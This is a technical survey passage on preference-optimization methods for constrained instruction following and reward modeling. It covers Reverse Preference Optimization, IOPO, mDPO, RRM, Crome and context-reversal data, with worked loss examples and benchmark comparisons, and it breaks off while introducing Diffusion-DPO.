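When an instruction has many constraints, developers often make pairs by sampling several answers and preferring the one that meets the most constraints. Huang and colleagues point out that the preferred answer may break constraints that the rejected one meets. If one answer meets constraints A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F, the first is preferred, but training on the pair also favours breaking E and F. Counting constraints also can't rank ties, such as the 70-word harbour answer without "boat" and the 40-word answer with it.

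A winner that meets every constraint would solve both problems, but weak models rarely write one. With five sampled answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B supplied a perfect winner for 59% of requests with fewer than five constraints, and for only 23% of those with five or more. Reverse Preference Optimization, the method of Huang and colleagues, turns any answer into a perfect winner by editing the prompt:

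1. The model writes five answers, and a language model judges each one against each constraint.
2. The method takes any two answers that differ on at least one constraint and picks one as the winner.
3. A language model reverses every constraint that the winner broke and leaves the others alone. The two answers form a pair under this edited prompt.
4. The method swaps the roles and forms a second pair, under a prompt edited to fit the other answer.

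The long harbour answer still wins when the prompt asks for at least 50 words without "boat", but the short answer wins under the companion prompt, which asks for fewer than 50 words with "boat". In each case, the winner meets both constraints and the other answer meets neither. In the example with constraints A to F, the winner's lead grows from one constraint to five.

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the normalising terms cancel as usual. The loss adds a margin to the ordinary one:

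$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - \gamma g\big)\big]$$

Δ_w and Δ_l are the same log-ratios of policy to reference model as in ordinary DPO, but computed under the edited prompt, and g is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.05, so to keep the loss the same, the gap between Δ_w and Δ_l must grow by 0.5 for each such constraint.

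The two pairs contain the same answers with opposite winners, so the model can't do well on both by always preferring the same answer. Suppose it prefers the long harbour answer by a margin of 1 whatever the prompt. Leaving γ aside, its loss is 0.31 on one pair and 1.31 on the other, or 1.63 in total. With no preference, its loss would be 0.69 on each pair, or 1.39 in total. The model can get below 1.39 only if its preference depends on the constraints.

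### How much reversal adds

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate users and assistants, give each assistant a list of standing constraints, and write 2,440 conversations between them. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which contains 500 five-turn conversations with similar standing constraints, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval, a benchmark scored by a program, to three turns. The SysBench score below averages three measures: the share of constraints met, the share of answers that meet all of their constraints, and how long a conversation stays free of mistakes.

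| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by counting | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| KTO with edited prompts | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| Reverse Preference Optimization | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad. Huang and colleagues made good examples by deleting from the prompt the constraints that the answer had broken, much as Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) does, and bad examples by deleting the constraints that the answer had met. Reversal beat this baseline clearly on SysBench but by only 0.4 points on Multi-IF. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't show that reversing a constraint is better than deleting it.

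Reversal used about 20,000 pairs in this comparison and DPO used 5,000, because reversal gets two pairs from almost any two answers. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the SysBench test with equal numbers of pairs.

| Number of pairs | DPO | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| 15,000 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| 20,000 | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The extra data explain little of the gain. But the score for reversal falls and then rises again as the data grow, which suggests that results vary by a point or two between runs. Without the margin, reversal scored 65.5, so 2.9 of the 4.6 points gained over DPO come from the reversed prompts. The other 1.7 come from the margin, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain over DPO also depended on the model. It was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-72B.

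Preference pairs seem to work better for training when one answer clearly beats the other. When Huang and colleagues trained only on pairs whose answers differed on one constraint, the SysBench score was 63.4, close to DPO's. The score was 65.8 with a difference of two constraints and 65.7 with three or more. They suggest that a judge's occasional mistake can reverse a one-constraint lead but rarely a larger one.

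### Is learning a constraint like learning its opposite?

The method assumes that learning a constraint is like learning its opposite, but these results don't test that assumption. If one answer meets a constraint and the other breaks it, the model trains on the original constraint in one pair and the reversed constraint in the other, so the benefit could come from the original or from seeing both together. A direct test would train only on reversed constraints and measure compliance with the originals.

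The premise may well fail for some constraints. "End every reply with a question" requires the model to do something unusual, while "never end a reply with a question" describes what it mostly does anyway, so a model can obey the second perfectly without learning anything about the first.

Reversal also can't teach a constraint that every sampled answer breaks. If the prompt asks for a closing question and no answer has one, the method reverses that constraint in both prompts. Both answers then satisfy the reversed version, so the constraint no longer separates them. Each constraint needs at least one answer that meets it, though no single answer has to meet them all.

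Some constraints have no usable opposite. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals by hand and judged 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% bad. The other 2.4% were attempts to reverse constraints of this kind, such as a target audience of high school girls, an instruction to reveal the answer after three wrong guesses, and a scale for grading answers from 1 to 10.

Most of the bad reversals replaced a constraint with a rival instead of its negation:

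| Original constraint | Bad reversal | Correct reversal |
|---|---|---|
| End with an exclamation mark | End with a period | Don't end with an exclamation mark |
| Use at least one metaphor | Use at most one metaphor | Use no metaphors |
| Encourage users who mention failed attempts | Criticise them | Don't encourage them |

Bad and impossible reversals make up 10.8% of the sample. If errors are independent, a prompt with three reversed constraints has a 29% chance of containing at least one bad or impossible reversal. The damage is probably limited, because these errors tend to shrink the winner's lead and seldom make the loser the better response. For example, if the winner ends with a question mark and the loser with an exclamation mark, neither satisfies "end with a period", so the preference depends on the other constraints.

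A correctly reversed prompt can also require a response nobody should want. One of Huang and colleagues' example constraints requires a medical assistant to send users with heart attack symptoms to a proper medical institution. The reversed constraint forbids this advice, so an answer without it would be preferred. The companion pair teaches the original constraint, so the model may simply learn to follow whichever constraint it receives. Scores in mathematics and programming barely changed after training, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model gives such advice less often when the prompt doesn't mention it.

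*STAIF* (2026) limits preference pairs to soft constraints, such as tone. For hard constraints, it uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks, on the grounds that preference methods give too weak a learning signal. Preference learning would then not cover word limits, where the premise about opposites is most plausible.

### One answer under two prompts

A pair can also hold the answer fixed and change the context. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for models that answer questions about images. They first trained a model with DPO twice, once normally and once with every image removed from the data. The two versions scored about the same on a test of questions about images. DPO had apparently taught the model which answers people like in general, but little about which answers fit an image. They therefore added pairs that keep the same correct answer but use the original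 image as the winning context and a randomly cropped version as the losing one. AgentHER likewise builds pairs from the old and new goals of a failed run.

Unlike a relabeled success, this kind of pair can include the original request. If that request is the losing context, training directly lowers the probability of the failed answer in response to it. But the pair contains no example of what the model should write instead.

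The normalising terms cause a further difficulty. Write Δ(x, y) for the log-ratio of answer y under prompt x. Putting DPO's expression for the reward on both sides gives

$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = \beta\,[\Delta(x_1,y) - \Delta(x_2,y)] + \beta\,[\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)]$$

The last bracket doesn't vanish, because the prompts differ. The loss of Wang and colleagues leaves it out.

The harbour request shows how large the omission can be. Suppose the reference model writes at least 50 words 90% of the time, whatever limit the prompt sets, and ignore the word "boat". Prompt x₁ asks for at least 50 words and x₂ for fewer than 50. A good answer has a reward of 2, a bad one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Z(x) averages e raised to the reward over the reference model's answers, so

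$$Z(x_1) = 0.9\,e^2 + 0.1 \approx 6.75, \qquad Z(x_2) = 0.1\,e^2 + 0.9 \approx 1.64$$

The best policy's log-ratio for any answer is its reward minus log Z(x).

| | x₁, at least 50 words | x₂, fewer than 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model answers well | 90% | 10% |
| log Z(x) | 1.91 | 0.49 |
| Best policy answers well | 98.5% | 45.1% |
| Best log-ratio for a good answer | 0.09 | 1.51 |
| Best log-ratio for a bad answer | −1.91 | −0.49 |

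A good answer to x₁ and a good answer to x₂ have the same reward, so a judge should be indifferent between them. But their log-ratios differ by 1.42. The log-ratio measures how much more likely training made an answer, and the 90% success rate on x₁ left little room to rise. Without the normalising terms, the formula wrongly predicts that 80% of judges would prefer the good answer to x₂.

The 70-word answer is good under x₁ and bad under x₂. The true difference in reward is 2, but under the best policy the log-ratios differ by only 0.58, so the loss pushes about three times as hard as it would with the normalising terms included. For a 40-word answer, which fits x₂, the log-ratios differ by 3.42, and the loss pushes only about a quarter as hard as it would with those terms.

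With hindsight relabeling, this error would mostly go in one direction. A relabeler looks for a request that the model's answer fulfils, so the edited prompt usually asks for something the model does often, while the original asks for something it does rarely. Nearly every pair would then push the policy too hard, like the pair with the 70-word answer. In the example, the policy already answers x₁ well 98.5% of the time, so the extra push would mostly have to make long answers rarer under x₂.

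Leaving log Z(x) out of the loss is defensible, because comparisons within one prompt determine the reward only up to a function of the prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues showed. One can therefore choose a reward for which log Z(x) is 0 everywhere. That reward measures improvement over the reference model, and it gives a good answer 0.09 under x₁ and 1.51 under x₂. This choice is consistent, but a judge asked which of two prompts an answer fits better isn't reporting improvement over the reference model.

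The shortcut has worked reasonably well in practice. Compared with DPO, the method of Wang and colleagues cut the rate of answers with invented details from 56% to 42% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 65% to 54% in a 7-billion-parameter one. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* shows that the missing term changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, which may be one reason the shortcut works.

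Part of the gain may also come from a term that Wang and colleagues added to discourage the model from making a correct answer less likely than it was at the start. This term counters the problem that Im and colleagues discuss, in which DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely.

### Dealing with the leftover term

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another in *Relative Preference Optimization*. They write out both normalising terms and then drop them, arguing that similar prompts should have similar values of Z(x). To make dropping the terms safer, they give little weight to pairs of dissimilar prompts. Their method is different from the one by Huang and colleagues, which has the same initials.

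In a test on dialogues with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 72.3% of the time after DPO. The share fell to 68.4% when every pair of prompts had equal weight, and rose to 78.5% when pairs were weighted by similarity. Comparisons between unrelated prompts are therefore harmful, although the leftover terms may not be the reason. The model may instead learn nothing from a bad answer about taxes that helps it answer a question on photosynthesis.

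For edited constraints, though, similar wording is a poor predictor of similar normalising terms. "At least 50 words" and "fewer than 50 words" are nearly the same text, yet their terms differ by 1.42 in the example. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z(x) among their method's limitations and suggest training a network to estimate Z(x).

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, replace the probability of the answer given the prompt with the joint probability of prompt and answer. This adds a term to the log-ratio:

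$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

They describe the new term as a correction for the prompt's own probability. It also solves the cancellation problem. If prompt and answer count as one text, a single normalising constant Z covers all texts and cancels in every comparison. The best joint policy multiplies each text's probability by e^{r(x,y)/β}/Z, and adding this up over all answers to x gives

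$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \log Z(x) - \log Z$$

Once training has converged, the correction therefore equals the missing normalising term, up to a constant. In the harbour example, it would differ by 1.42 between the two prompts, exactly enough to remove the false preference. But the model also learns to write some prompts more often than others, which doesn't help someone who supplies the prompt.

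A judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer more often with Bansal and colleagues' method than with DPO, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues. People can compare answers to different prompts, but somewhat less reliably than answers to the same prompt. For summaries, two annotators agreed 69% of the time when both answers had the same prompt and 62% when the prompts differed. For dialogues, the figures were 70.1% and 68.8%.

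### Crossing two prompts with two answers

A third arrangement compares different prompts and still gets rid of the normalising terms. In *IOPO* (Input-Output Preference Optimization), Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind HiR, start with an instruction x₁ and an answer y₁ that fully meets it. A language model creates x₂ by changing the constraints in x₁ so that y₁ no longer complies. This is the reverse of hindsight relabeling, which edits the prompt to turn a failure into a success. The model then writes a new answer y₂ for x₂, which is kept only if it gets a perfect score.

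The two prompts and two answers make four combinations. Zhang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to groups, and compare the total reward of the matched combinations with that of the mismatched ones:

$$r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)$$

Each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so log Z(x₁) and log Z(x₂) both cancel. Define the ordinary DPO margins under the two prompts as

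$$m_1 = \beta\,[\Delta(x_1,y_1) - \Delta(x_1,y_2)], \qquad m_2 = \beta\,[\Delta(x_2,y_2) - \Delta(x_2,y_1)]$$

The expression then equals m₁ + m₂, and the loss is −log σ(m₁ + m₂).

Zhang and colleagues present the loss differently. They write it as the average of two "output" comparisons, which hold the prompt fixed, and two "input" comparisons, which hold the answer fixed. But the input comparisons contain the same four log-ratios with the same signs:

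$$\beta\,[\Delta(x_1,y_1) - \Delta(x_2,y_1)] + \beta\,[\Delta(x_2,y_2) - \Delta(x_1,y_2)] = m_1 + m_2$$

Adding the input comparisons and dividing by two therefore leaves the sum of the two DPO margins unchanged, so the input preference adds no new term. IOPO differs from DPO on the same pairs by adding the margins inside one logarithm, while DPO gives each pair its own loss, for a total of −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂). Reverse Preference Optimization also crosses two prompts with two answers, but it keeps the losses separate.

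| Margin under x₁ | Margin under x₂ | IOPO loss | Two separate DPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.69 | 2.25 |

In the second row, training has moved the model towards the wrong answer to x₂, but the IOPO loss is as low as in the first row because the large margin under x₁ offsets the negative margin under x₂. The separate losses would push that negative margin up about six times as hard.

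The sum also has the advantage that anything that depends only on the answer cancels, just as anything that depends only on the prompt does, so the loss falls only if the model learns how prompts and answers fit together. In the third row, training has made the model favor y₁ more under both prompts, perhaps because it is better written, and the IOPO loss is log 2, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. But once the model has learned which answer fits which prompt, the IOPO loss does nothing to remove a general preference for y₁. Separate losses do, because for a given sum they are lowest when the two margins are equal.

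SymMPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, targets the imbalance directly. It pairs each image with a similar one that has its own correct answer, uses two separate DPO losses, and adds a small penalty on the squared difference between the two margins. With SymMPO, 42.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on MMHal-Bench contained invented details, compared with 50.0% for the mDPO loss on the same images and questions. Without the penalty, the rate for SymMPO was 54.2%. The benchmark has only 96 images, so the penalty made a difference of about 11 answers. On another benchmark, which asks for detailed descriptions, SymMPO and mDPO both did worse than plain DPO.

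### Does coupling the margins help?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on TRACE, their set of about 119,000 instructions, which average 4.4 constraints each. For the DPO baseline, they asked a language model to write a deliberately worse answer to each instruction. They also removed parts of the IOPO loss while keeping the crossed data. The table shows averages of eight scores from four benchmarks.

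| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with deliberately worse answers | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Crossed data, comparing prompts only | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Crossed data, comparing answers only | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The third row is the closest to a fair test of the coupling, because its loss compares y₁ with y₂ under each prompt separately. The crossed data account for 1.3 and 1.1 points of the improvement over DPO, and the coupling for another 1.5 and 1.4. On IFEval, where the reported gains were largest, the data mattered more than the coupling. Llama met every constraint in 74.3% of prompts before training, 71.5% after DPO, 77.9% after training on the crossed pairs with separate losses, and 78.2% after IOPO. A good answer to a slightly different instruction seems to be more useful as the rejected response than a deliberately bad answer.

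Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO on both crossed pairs to match IOPO's token count. They report that IOPO still scored higher, and conclude that its advantage comes from better modelling of constraints rather than from more text. They show this baseline's scores only in charts, but its pairs and loss appear to be the same as those in the third row. With Qwen2-7B, the baseline and the third-row method both beat plain DPO on IFEval and fell slightly below it on the same two measures of another benchmark.

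The conclusion about constraints is less certain than the scores, because the coupled loss contains no comparison that the separate losses lack. A simpler explanation is that coupling changes how long training keeps widening the margins. If both margins equal m, the IOPO loss is −log σ(2m), which flattens sooner than −log σ(m) and has the same effect as doubling β. IOPO might therefore stay closer to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout. A run with separate losses and a larger β would show whether this is the cause.

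These experiments also give some idea of what the leftover normalising term costs. It is present in the second row of the table, which compares prompts only, and that version did slightly worse than comparing answers for Qwen and equally well for Llama. The term also returns in a cheaper variant of IOPO that Zhang and colleagues suggest for business use. The variant keeps only the half of the formula that treats y₁ as the matched answer:

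$$\beta\,[\,2\,\Delta(x_1,y_1) - \Delta(x_1,y_2) - \Delta(x_2,y_1)\,]$$

Here x₁ has a total weight of +1 and x₂ of −1, so log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂) doesn't cancel. The variant scored 0.48 points below full IOPO on average and about 2 points above DPO. The leftover term seems to do little harm when the edits are small and made without regard to which prompt is easier for the model. A relabeler that always turns hard requests into easy ones would be a tougher test.

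Deleting constraints from a prompt creates a flaw in the data that the loss can't correct. To make x₂, the language model is told at random to add, revise, or delete constraints so that y₁ no longer complies. But an answer that meets every constraint also meets any subset of them, so after a deletion y₁ would still be a correct answer to x₂, and the pair would teach the model to avoid it there. A final check by the same language model may have caught some of these cases. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) builds pairs by treating answers that satisfy both the original and the edited instruction separately from those that satisfy only one.

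## Can changed prompts teach a reward model to read the request?

Edited prompts can also help train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Developers use the score to train a policy with reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several sampled answers. If the reward model ignores part of a request, the policy will probably learn to ignore it too.

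Most reward models learn from the same kind of preference pairs as direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the model's score. A model can often widen the gap between the two scores without using the prompt.

### Counting words

Suppose the training data consist of three comparisons.

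| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a harbour. | 70 words | 40 words |
| Explain the tides. | 120 words | 80 words |
| Plan a day in Lisbon. | 150 words | 90 words |

A model that ignores the prompt and gives one point per ten words has score gaps of 3, 4 and 6 between the preferred and rejected answers. Its average loss is 0.02, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But if a user asks for a passage about a harbour in under 50 words, the model gives the 70-word answer a 95% probability of being the better one. A model could also learn to reward polish or bullet points if every preferred answer had them. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because no comparison shows the same two answers under a different prompt.

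Real data are less one-sided. In the 700,000 comparisons used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. Even so, strong reward models can depend mostly on the answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompts in the training data of a reward model called QRM-Llama3-8B with other prompts from the same data. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

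They split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free part, r₂, is the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related part, r₁, is the rest. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the prompt-free gap is the number d that leaves the rest of the model indifferent on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

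The average is over prompts, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced both answers. The left side falls as d rises, so a simple search finds d without a second reward model.

The 70-word and 40-word harbour answers can be scored under two equally likely prompts, one with no word limit and one with a limit of 50 words. If the long answer leads by 3 points without the limit and by 1 point with it, then d is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. This model has learned to shift its scores towards the short answer when there is a limit, but its general preference for length is stronger, so the long answer still scores higher.

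The split depends on the data as well as the model. If only one prompt in the dataset could have produced the two answers, d equals the whole gap, and even a model whose scores depend heavily on the prompt would appear not to use it.

Mao and colleagues use d to decide when to train on each comparison. They update the model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and put the others back for later. With 300,000 ordinary comparisons, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72% to 82% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Their method reorders the data without changing any training prompts.

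### Good answers to the wrong prompt

Liu and colleagues change the data. To each prompt's own two answers, they add four from two other randomly chosen examples, which makes 15 possible pairs. One is the original comparison. Eight pair one of the prompt's own answers with an added one, and the prompt's own answer counts as the winner, even if it lost the original comparison. The other six contain two added answers and count as ties, with a target probability of one half.

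A reward model that only counts words fails on these pairs. The 70-word harbour answer should score higher than the 120-word tides answer under the harbour prompt and lower under the tides prompt, but a word counter scores the longer answer higher both times. Under the Lisbon prompt the two should tie, but the word counter scores the longer answer 5 points higher, which gives a loss of 2.51 instead of the 0.69 a tie would give.

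Most of the added pairs are easy for an ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues ran one on half of the pairs and kept only those where its prediction missed the target by at least 0.2. About 1.7 million of 4.9 million remained, so the model was already within 0.2 of the target on roughly two thirds of them.

The resulting model, based on Gemma-2 9B, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training. When each reward model was used to choose the data for a round of DPO, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5% with the new model and 33.5% with the ordinary one. A method that only separates length from quality reached 48.3%, so most of this improvement may come from removing the preference for long answers. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7% and slightly raised the score on a second benchmark. *Adversarial Training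 of Reward Models* (2025), from a separate team, also found that comparisons with answers to other prompts were effective.

### A tie under an irrelevant question

Ties play a larger role in Crome, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They take two answers to one question and put both under an unrelated question. In one example, two accounts of the themes of *The Chances*, a Renaissance comedy, appear under a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither account answers the question, so the label is a tie. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss is

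$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when Δ is 0. Any preference for the longer or better formatted account raises the loss, and nobody has to list such features in advance.

Crome also adds comparisons that keep the original question. A language model lists the qualities that matter for that question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The table shows RewardBench scores for Gemma-2-9B from both papers, which used different training data.

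| Experiment and method | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary | 80.6 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, RRM | 84.2 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

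RRM's only gain in both experiments was on Chat Hard, the more difficult conversations. Its effects on safety and reasoning changed direction between the two. Srivastava and colleagues tested six combinations of base model and reward model type, and RRM improved Chat Hard in all of them. Crome had the best average in all six but did worse than RRM on Chat Hard in three.

It's hard to say how much of Crome's improvement comes from changing the question. Every version with ties did better than the version with only rewritten answers, so ties help. But one of the versions with ties kept the original question and made ties by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched the preferred answer's. That version did best on a test of whether harmless changes in wording affect the score.

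Tie labels also treat every preference that doesn't depend on the prompt as a bias, but some of these preferences are sound. An answer with invented facts or dangerous instructions is worse than one without them, even if neither addresses the question. Crome's safety score suggests that the ties didn't harm safety much, although the rewritten answers could have offset some of the harm.

### Contexts that reverse the preference

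*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adds a context to a prompt and two on-topic answers, and the context decides which answer wins. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first wins if the context asks for nutritional facts and historical data, and the second wins if it asks about the food industry's economy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two versions of the data, one with short criteria like these and one with scenarios, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

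As in Reverse Preference Optimization, every pair of answers appears twice with opposite winners, so a model that ignores the context gets exactly half the labels right.

The researchers fine-tuned a reward model with 7 billion parameters on these data and some ordinary comparisons. Its accuracy on new examples stayed at 51% without the context, as it should, but with the context it rose from 86.7% to 98.5% on criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% on scenarios. On another group's data, where system prompts provide the context, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. It also rose slightly on RewardBench without added context, from 81.8% to 83.8%, so the reversals didn't erase the model's ordinary preferences.

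A harder test used real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Without a context, the tuned model agreed with the voters 77% of the time. Pitis and colleagues then added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that fully obeyed would have agreed with the voters about 23% of the time, but the tuned model still agreed 52% of the time, so the instruction had weakened its usual preferences without reversing them.

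Reversed labels can also make a reward model worse. Mao and colleagues changed some prompts by adding a sentence that asked for the longest or shortest possible response, and swapped the labels to match. After ordinary training on the mixture, a 1-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score fell from 52.0% to 46.4%, worse than guessing. The model had learned a general preference for the answers that people had originally rejected. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap brought the score back to 51.6%. This model was barely better than chance to begin with, and its training data used only two added sentences, while Pitis and colleagues started from a good reward model and used thousands of different contexts. Either difference could explain why reversal worked for them.

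### Checking the topic, then counting words

When a question about electronics is paired with an answer about a Renaissance play, the mismatch is obvious. A reward model can get such examples right just by checking whether the answer is on topic, and still score on-topic answers as it did before.

In the earlier example, suppose the model gives 0 points to any off-topic answer and 20 points plus one per ten words to any on-topic answer. This rule fits all three original comparisons as well as word counting did. It scores every on-topic answer at least 24 points above every borrowed one, and it gives two borrowed answers the same score. It also passes a test with random prompts, because the gap between two answers disappears when both are off topic. But it still scores the 70-word harbour answer higher when the request sets a limit of 50 words.

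Liu and colleagues argue that their added pairs remove the influence of features that depend only on the answers. Their proof doesn't exclude a rule that favors length only among on-topic answers, because such a rule technically depends on the prompt. In practice, though, training doesn't seem to teach this rule fully. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers averaged 1,770 characters with RRM and 2,992 with ordinary training. The borrowed answers evidently weakened the preference for length even among on-topic answers.

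Researchers on dialogue systems met the same problem earlier. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) explains that models trained with random wrong replies learn to judge a reply by how closely its content resembles the conversation. A random reply can also be acceptable by chance, which makes its label wrong. The paper instead creates replies that stay on topic but contain errors, for example by corrupting parts of a good reply. In *PNEG* (2022), Lee, Park and colleagues had a large language model write such replies, which worked better than other automatic methods.

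Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the match between answer and prompt directly in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They train a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The reconstruction error is low when the answer reflects what the prompt asked for. They use this error to adjust the reward model's loss, so that training pushes harder on pairs where the preferred answer matches the prompt better. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

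The error was lower for a good answer than for a restyled copy in up to 87.7% of cases, but it separated preferred from rejected answers only about half the time, no better than guessing. Both answers in an ordinary comparison usually address the prompt, so they differ little in relevance. Safe refusals also scored as less relevant than harmful answers that did what the user asked. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer matches the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

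Context reversals are harder to solve by matching topics, but a model can still sometimes do it. In the pizza example, a model can choose correctly just by matching the criterion about economics to the answer about economics. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the examples rather easy to keep the labels reliable. A reversed word limit would be a stricter test, because neither answer resembles the limit more than the other does. The next section takes up a similar question about easy and hard edits to image captions.

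Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well reward models use such details. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts, each meant to make a different answer the best. In the task on defining armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. All four answers are on topic, so a reward model can't identify the best one by checking the topic alone.

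The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time (chance is 50%) and among all four 49% of the time (chance is 25%). Models trained with DPO can also serve as reward models, through their log-ratios. One of these reached only 55% on pairs, while a dedicated reward model from the same family reached 63%.

### Scores for different prompts

RRM, Crome and the context reversals compare two answers to the same prompt, so, like DPO, they don't determine how scores compare across prompts. None of them directly teaches a reward model to tell whether an answer suits the edited request better than the original request, or which relabeled examples are worth keeping.

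In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this hurts when someone selects the best 30% of answers from many prompts. They trained models on groups of four answers with human ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned only how the ratings differed within each group. Another also learned to make its average score for each group match the average human rating. The first version was slightly better at ranking two answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy versus 75.3%), but the second selected answers rated 0.12 points higher on average.

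Existing reward models, including those trained only on comparisons, carry some useful information in how their scores differ between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's typical score, every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across six models. This information depends on the prompt's text. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating dropped from a range of 0.40 to 0.58 to nearly zero. In a preliminary test, however, a policy trained on data filtered by the raw scores did no better than one trained on data filtered by the adjusted scores.

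## What do rewritten captions teach an image generator?

For a text-to-image generator, the context is a caption and the response is a picture. Generators often draw attractive pictures that get part of the caption wrong, such as the number of boats in a harbour. Developers can pay people to compare pictures, but editing captions is much cheaper. A language model can change "three boats" to "five boats", so that a picture that matched the original caption doesn't match the new one.

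### How a caption steers a diffusion model

Most image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the developer takes a picture y with caption x and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$y_t = \alpha_t\, y + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

The step t sets how much noise is mixed into the picture, from almost none to almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy picture y_t, the caption x and the step t, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, x, t)‖². To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps.

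A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, which the network uses at every step. A very noisy picture of an animal could be a cat or a dog, and the caption helps determine which noise the network removes. The network usually predicts the noise less accurately when the caption is false, so its error also measures how well a caption fits a picture.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs the probability of a response, which is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation, uses the prediction error instead. The log-ratio Δ(x, y) of trained to reference model becomes

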